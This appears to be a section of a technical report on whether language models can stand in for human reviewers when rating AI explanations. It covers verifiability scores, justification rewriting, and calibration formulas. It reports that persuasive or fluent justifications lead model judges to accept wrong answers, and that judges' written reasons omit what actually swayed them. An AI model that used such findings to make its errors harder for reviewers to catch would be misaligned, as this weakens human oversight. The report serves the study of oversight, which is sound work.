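Time pressure could matter a great deal, but none of these experiments varied it. Warren and colleagues gave everyone five minutes per claim, while neither Si and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues set a limit. In an earlier study, AI advice influenced pathology experts more when they were under time pressure, so a reviewer with twice the usual load may rely more on a short justification. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' experiment took two and a half times as long with the passages as with the justification, so a reviewer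 with one minute per claim might catch far fewer errors with the passages than the 54% reported.

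## Using language models as raters of explanations

Comparing two explanation designs can take more than a hundred reviewers, and a team that then changes the design has to recruit again. During prototyping, the team may want to use a language model instead, because it can judge thousands of outputs overnight and costs little to rerun. But the team then risks choosing an explainer that works for language models and not for people.

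### When a model can stand in for a reviewer

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, argue that a model rater doesn't have to match people's scores, as long as it ranks the explanation designs in the same order. Let H be the average human score for a design, M the model rater's score, and e = M − H the model's error. For designs A and B, the order is safe if

|e_A − e_B| < |H_A − H_B|

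Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors with design A and 50% with design B. A model rater that catches 85% and 78% scores too high by similar amounts (25 and 28 points), so it still ranks A higher. A model rater that catches 80% and 84% scores too high by 20 and 34 points, so it ranks B higher. To check whether the gaps are similar, a team needs the human scores it was hoping to do without. Even without those scores, the team can expect a model rater to be least reliable when the designs are close, or when one of them sways models more than it sways people.

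Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adaptations of five published studies of explanations. The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because three of the studies compared only three conditions, and half of all random orderings of three things have a correlation of at least 0.5. In the study where healthcare workers used explanations to improve a classifier, two Claude models had a correlation of −0.5 with the human results. Kenny and colleagues also moved one text-classification task to an appendix because the models were already accurate without explanations, which left little room for explanations to improve their accuracy. Contract review could easily have the same problem.

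Models also tend to give generous ratings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the models often rated an AI agent more favourably than people did.

### Balanced verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduces balanced verifiability, a score for how well a justification helps a model rater tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater can't inflate the score by judging generously. The rater judges each answer twice, once from the question and answer alone and once with the justification. The answers fall into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and whether the judgment without the justification was right. Balanced verifiability is the rater's accuracy with the justification, averaged over the four cells.

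The example below has 100 answers, 90 of them right.

| Cell | Answers | Rater who accepts everything | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accepted without the justification | 80 | 80 correct (100%) | 76 correct (95%) |
| Right answer, rejected without the justification | 10 | 10 correct (100%) | 8 correct (80%) |
| Wrong answer, rejected without the justification | 6 | 0 correct (0%) | 5 correct (83%) |
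| Wrong answer, accepted without the justification | 4 | 0 correct (0%) | 2 correct (50%) |
| Overall accuracy | | 90% | 91% |
| Balanced verifiability | | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The balanced score clearly separates the two raters because the ten wrong answers together count as much as the ninety right ones. Splitting the cases by the judgment made without the justification also keeps a large number of easy cases from obscuring the results on the hard ones.

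The score is noisy because the four answers in the smallest cell make up a quarter of it, so a single changed verdict there moves it by 0.06. The score also gives equal weight to confirming right answers and catching wrong ones, so a team that cares mainly about missed errors should look at the two wrong-answer cells separately.

### Whether the model raters behave like the students

Zhu and colleagues compared three model raters (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) with 19 university students on 40 answers to competition-level maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without the justification and eight different ones with it, and had no calculator or scratch paper. The models judged all 40 answers with and without the justification, and did so both with and without a short space to reason first.

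The agreement figures are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. This report adds the last column below, which estimates what kappa would be if the models' mistakes were independent of the students'. When half the answers are right, this is roughly (2a − 1)(2b − 1), where a and b are the two accuracies.

| What the model rater had | Students' accuracy | Models' accuracy | Reported kappa | Kappa if mistakes were unrelated |
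|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 83.6% | 55.0% | 0.065 | 0.07 |
| Answer only, with reasoning | 83.6% | 85.0% | 0.481 | 0.47 |
| Justification | 80.9% | 84.8% | 0.501 | 0.43 |
| Justification, with reasoning | 80.9% | 90.8% | 0.488 | 0.50 |

A model and a student gave the same verdict about three times in four (a kappa of 0.5). Zhu and colleagues call this agreement high, but nearly all of it follows from both being right most of the time. A team wants to learn from a simulated reviewer which wrong answers people would fall for, and there is little sign that the models and the students fell for the same ones.

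The table also shows that a team using models without reasoning as raters would greatly overestimate how much justifications help people. Without reasoning, the models' accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justification, while the students' accuracy fell from 83.6% to 80.9%. The students' drop amounts to four judgments out of 152 and could be chance, but they clearly did not gain 30 points as the models did. The models' low starting point is partly an artefact, because the researchers picked the 40 answers so that direct verdicts on the answer alone would be right about half the time.

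For the rest of the paper, Zhu and colleagues therefore let the models reason when they see only the answer, but not when they also see the justification. These settings came closest to the students, and under them the models' accuracy barely changes (85.0% to 84.8%). But the researchers chose and validated the settings on the same 40 answers. Also, between the two judgments, the rater gains a justification and can no longer reason, so if it then accepts a wrong answer that it had rejected, either change could be responsible.

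### Do better models write justifications that are harder to check?

Zhu and colleagues report that more accurate models tend to have lower balanced verifiability. The table shows their results on grade-school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (MATH500).

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K verifiability | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 |
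| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 46.5% | 0.764 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 48.8% | 0.782 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 78.7% | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 98.0% | 0.516 |

The trend is clear on GSM8K but much less clear on MATH500, where Llama 4 Maverick is 90% accurate and has the best score. Model size alone doesn't explain the trend either. The paper groups Qwen3 with the frontier models, but the version tested has 8 billion parameters, about as many as the small models.

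The fall comes almost entirely from wrong answers. When raters had accepted a wrong GSM8K answer from DeepSeek-V3 without a justification, they rejected it only 7% of the time after reading the justification. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that fluent training makes justifications for wrong answers more convincing.

A more mundane explanation is that a model with 98% accuracy fails only on the hardest problems, or on ones where the answer key is wrong, and small raters will struggle with those problems whatever the justification looks like. Half of Qwen3's MATH500 score depends on the 2% of its answers that were wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers could collect justifications from weak and strong models for the same wrong answer to the same question. Under either explanation, a better model's remaining errors are harder for a reviewer to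 spot.

The paper's other main claim, that training after the initial stage leaves verifiability flat, doesn't fit its own tables well. From the base model to the final release, balanced verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.13 for both model families on all four benchmarks tested. Most of the gain came from raters recognising right answers more often. Wrong answers were often no easier to catch, and for Tulu on GSM8K they became slightly harder to catch. Preference optimisation, the stage that trains a model towards responses people prefer, slightly lowered the GSM8K scores.

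All of these numbers warrant some caution because the paper reports three different scores for the final Tulu model on GSM8K (0.839, 0.788 and 0.757) without explaining the differences. The spread of 0.08 is as large as the biggest improvement from any rewriting method on the maths benchmarks.

### Rewriting the justification

The rewriting methods keep the model's answer and change only its justification. Three of them change only the style, by turning the justification into numbered steps, making it more formal or simplifying it. The table gives the range of changes in balanced verifiability across three small models. MMLU and TruthfulQA are sets of factual questions.

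| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.010 to +0.030 | −0.047 to −0.017 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Formal style | −0.003 to +0.028 | −0.040 to −0.015 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Simplified | −0.017 to +0.020 | −0.080 to −0.058 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.024 to +0.061 | +0.027 to +0.083 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
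| Oracle-rephrase | | | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Restyling worsened every model's score on GSM8K and had mixed effects elsewhere. Making the least confident justifications sound uncertain hardly helped either, mostly because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

Layout matters to human readers. Zhou and colleagues found that students located faulty steps more often when the solution appeared in an interactive format. People skim dense paragraphs, but a language model processes all of the text, so a layout that saves attention helps a model much less. A team that relies on a model rater could therefore drop a design that works for people.

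Reflect-and-rephrase compares the response with other answers to the same question. Take Kim and Lee's library problem, where the total is 42 books plus three times 42. Suppose a model answers 126, and most of the other answers are 168. In the "reflect" step, a language model lists where the answers and steps differ and rates how likely the original is to be right. In the "rephrase" step, it keeps the final answer of 126 but rewrites the justification to show the doubtful part, for instance by noting that the total may leave out the first day's 42 books.

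This raised the score for all three models on both maths benchmarks, but the gain didn't transfer to factual questions, where it lowered Tulu's TruthfulQA score by 0.069. With Llama on MATH500, raters caught 11 points more of the wrong answers but recognised 2 to 5 points fewer of the right ones, although Zhu and colleagues say that it doesn't make right answers harder to confirm.

In Oracle-rephrase, a small model splits the justification into claims, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 marks each one as correct, incorrect or not verifiable, and the small model adds a visible note after every claim that wasn't marked correct. With Llama on MMLU, raters who saw the justification without notes rejected 29% of the wrong answers that they had accepted without a justification. With the notes, they rejected 51%.

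The gain may come entirely from the rater following a stronger model's verdicts, not from better explanation. The rater can follow a note such as "this claim is incorrect" without understanding anything, and the claims can even include the final answer. Reflect-and-rephrase has a milder version of this problem, since its first step also elicits an opinion on whether the answer is right. A fair control would leave the original justification unchanged and add one line, such as "a stronger model marked two claims as incorrect" or "seven of ten other attempts gave a different answer". If that line raised the score as much, the rewriting would add nothing.

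A team with a stronger model it trusts can also use that model as the verifier and hold back the answers it rejects. The notes are better suited to cases where a person will make the decision, but no people judged the rewritten justifications, and the only comparison with people was on maths. Human reviewers might check the flagged claims carefully, or they might treat every claim without a note as approved.

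### What sways a model rater

Recent studies give more direct evidence that a convincing text can change a model rater's verdict. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation supporting the answer. The images included medical scans and charts.

| | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Deliberately persuasive text |
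|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and a signal detection analysis traced the change to a greater tendency to accept answers, similar to the wildlife study. Persuasive writing was no worse than a plain justification. Filler text had almost no effect, and explanations taken from another question made the models reject far more answers, so the models were responding to content that supported the answer. On easy questions, which the models themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

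Contrary to the trend, two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when shown an explanation. An instruction to judge conservatively helped on average, but the effect ranged from a 23-point improvement for one model to a slight decline for another, so a fix that works on one rater may not work on others.

The fluency of an explanation also affects how models rate it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers to factual questions, only 23% of which were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the answers when it saw only the answers and 88% when it also saw the reasoning behind them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate instead fell from 43% to 19% when it saw the reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, but the share of right answers it rejected also rose, from about 9% to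 44%. When the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant facts at the start of the reasoning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate dropped from 49% to 18%.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favour their own output, most strongly when they recognise it. Part of this could be a preference for text that is predictable to the model, but on coding tasks the bias remained when the comparison was limited to highly predictable text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a modest correlation, about −0.3 to −0.4, between how unpredictable an answer was to a model and how much the model preferred it. Choosing a rater from a different model family than the explainer is therefore sensible, but it won't remove every bias.

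Asking the rater for its reasons doesn't expose the problem. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labelling a response "New" made models more likely to choose it, and their written reasons rarely mentioned the label. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that the studies it reviews either didn't check such reasons or checked only whether they were coherent or consistent, not whether they were faithful.

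### Calibrating against a human sample

A team can find out how far to trust a model rater by having reviewers judge some of the same outputs:

1. Give the model rater the same question and material as the reviewers. Try it with and without reasoning, and pick the setting whose accuracy without an explanation is closest to theirs.
2. Draw a sample of right and wrong answers for every explanation design. Get verdicts from people who do the job, with two people on some of the answers to show how often reviewers agree with each other.
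3. Run at least two model raters from families that didn't write the answers or explanations. Remove labels that show the source, and include some explanations that are empty or belong to another question.
4. Compare the model's rejection rates with the reviewers', separately for right answers, wrong answers and each design. Check whether the model misses the same errors as the reviewers.
5. Confirm the chosen setting on human verdicts that played no part in choosing it, and repeat the comparison whenever the rater, the prompt or the explanation design changes.

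Language models may agree poorly with experts when rating explanations in legal work. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared models with a legal expert on whether extracted passages supported a court outcome. Kappa was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 at best, and even that estimate was unreliable because the sample had only 30 documents.

If the agreement is good enough, the team can correct the model's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula for imperfect medical tests to estimate how many answers are right. It can also estimate the share of errors that reviewers would catch, with the reviewers' verdicts in place of the correct labels. Let p be the share of wrong answers that the model rejects, a the share of reviewer-rejected answers that the model also rejects, and b the share of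 reviewer-accepted answers that the model also accepts:

estimated detection rate = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose reviewers see 100 wrong answers and reject 60. The model rejects 54 of those 60 (a = 0.9) and accepts 24 of the other 40 (b = 0.6). On 2,000 more wrong answers, the model rejects 70%. The corrected estimate of the share reviewers would reject is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 60%.

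If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers', as Zhu and colleagues' figures suggest they might be, a + b is close to 1. The formula then divides by a number close to zero, and the estimate is useless. The values of a and b can also change with the explanation, so each design needs its own sample.

Even in the favourable example, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the 100 human verdicts alone. If the judgments are independent, its 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way, while the human verdicts give 60% with a margin of 10. Lee and colleagues describe a case where about 200 human labels are needed to get an interval less than 10 points wide, and they recommend a pilot of 10 labels of each type to decide how to allocate the rest.

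*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative that subtracts the average gap between model and human verdicts. The model rejected 70 of the 100 sampled answers and the reviewers rejected 60, so the correction takes 10 points off the model's 70%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The 2,000 model verdicts narrow that margin by only one point, even though the kappa here is 0.52, slightly better than in the maths study.
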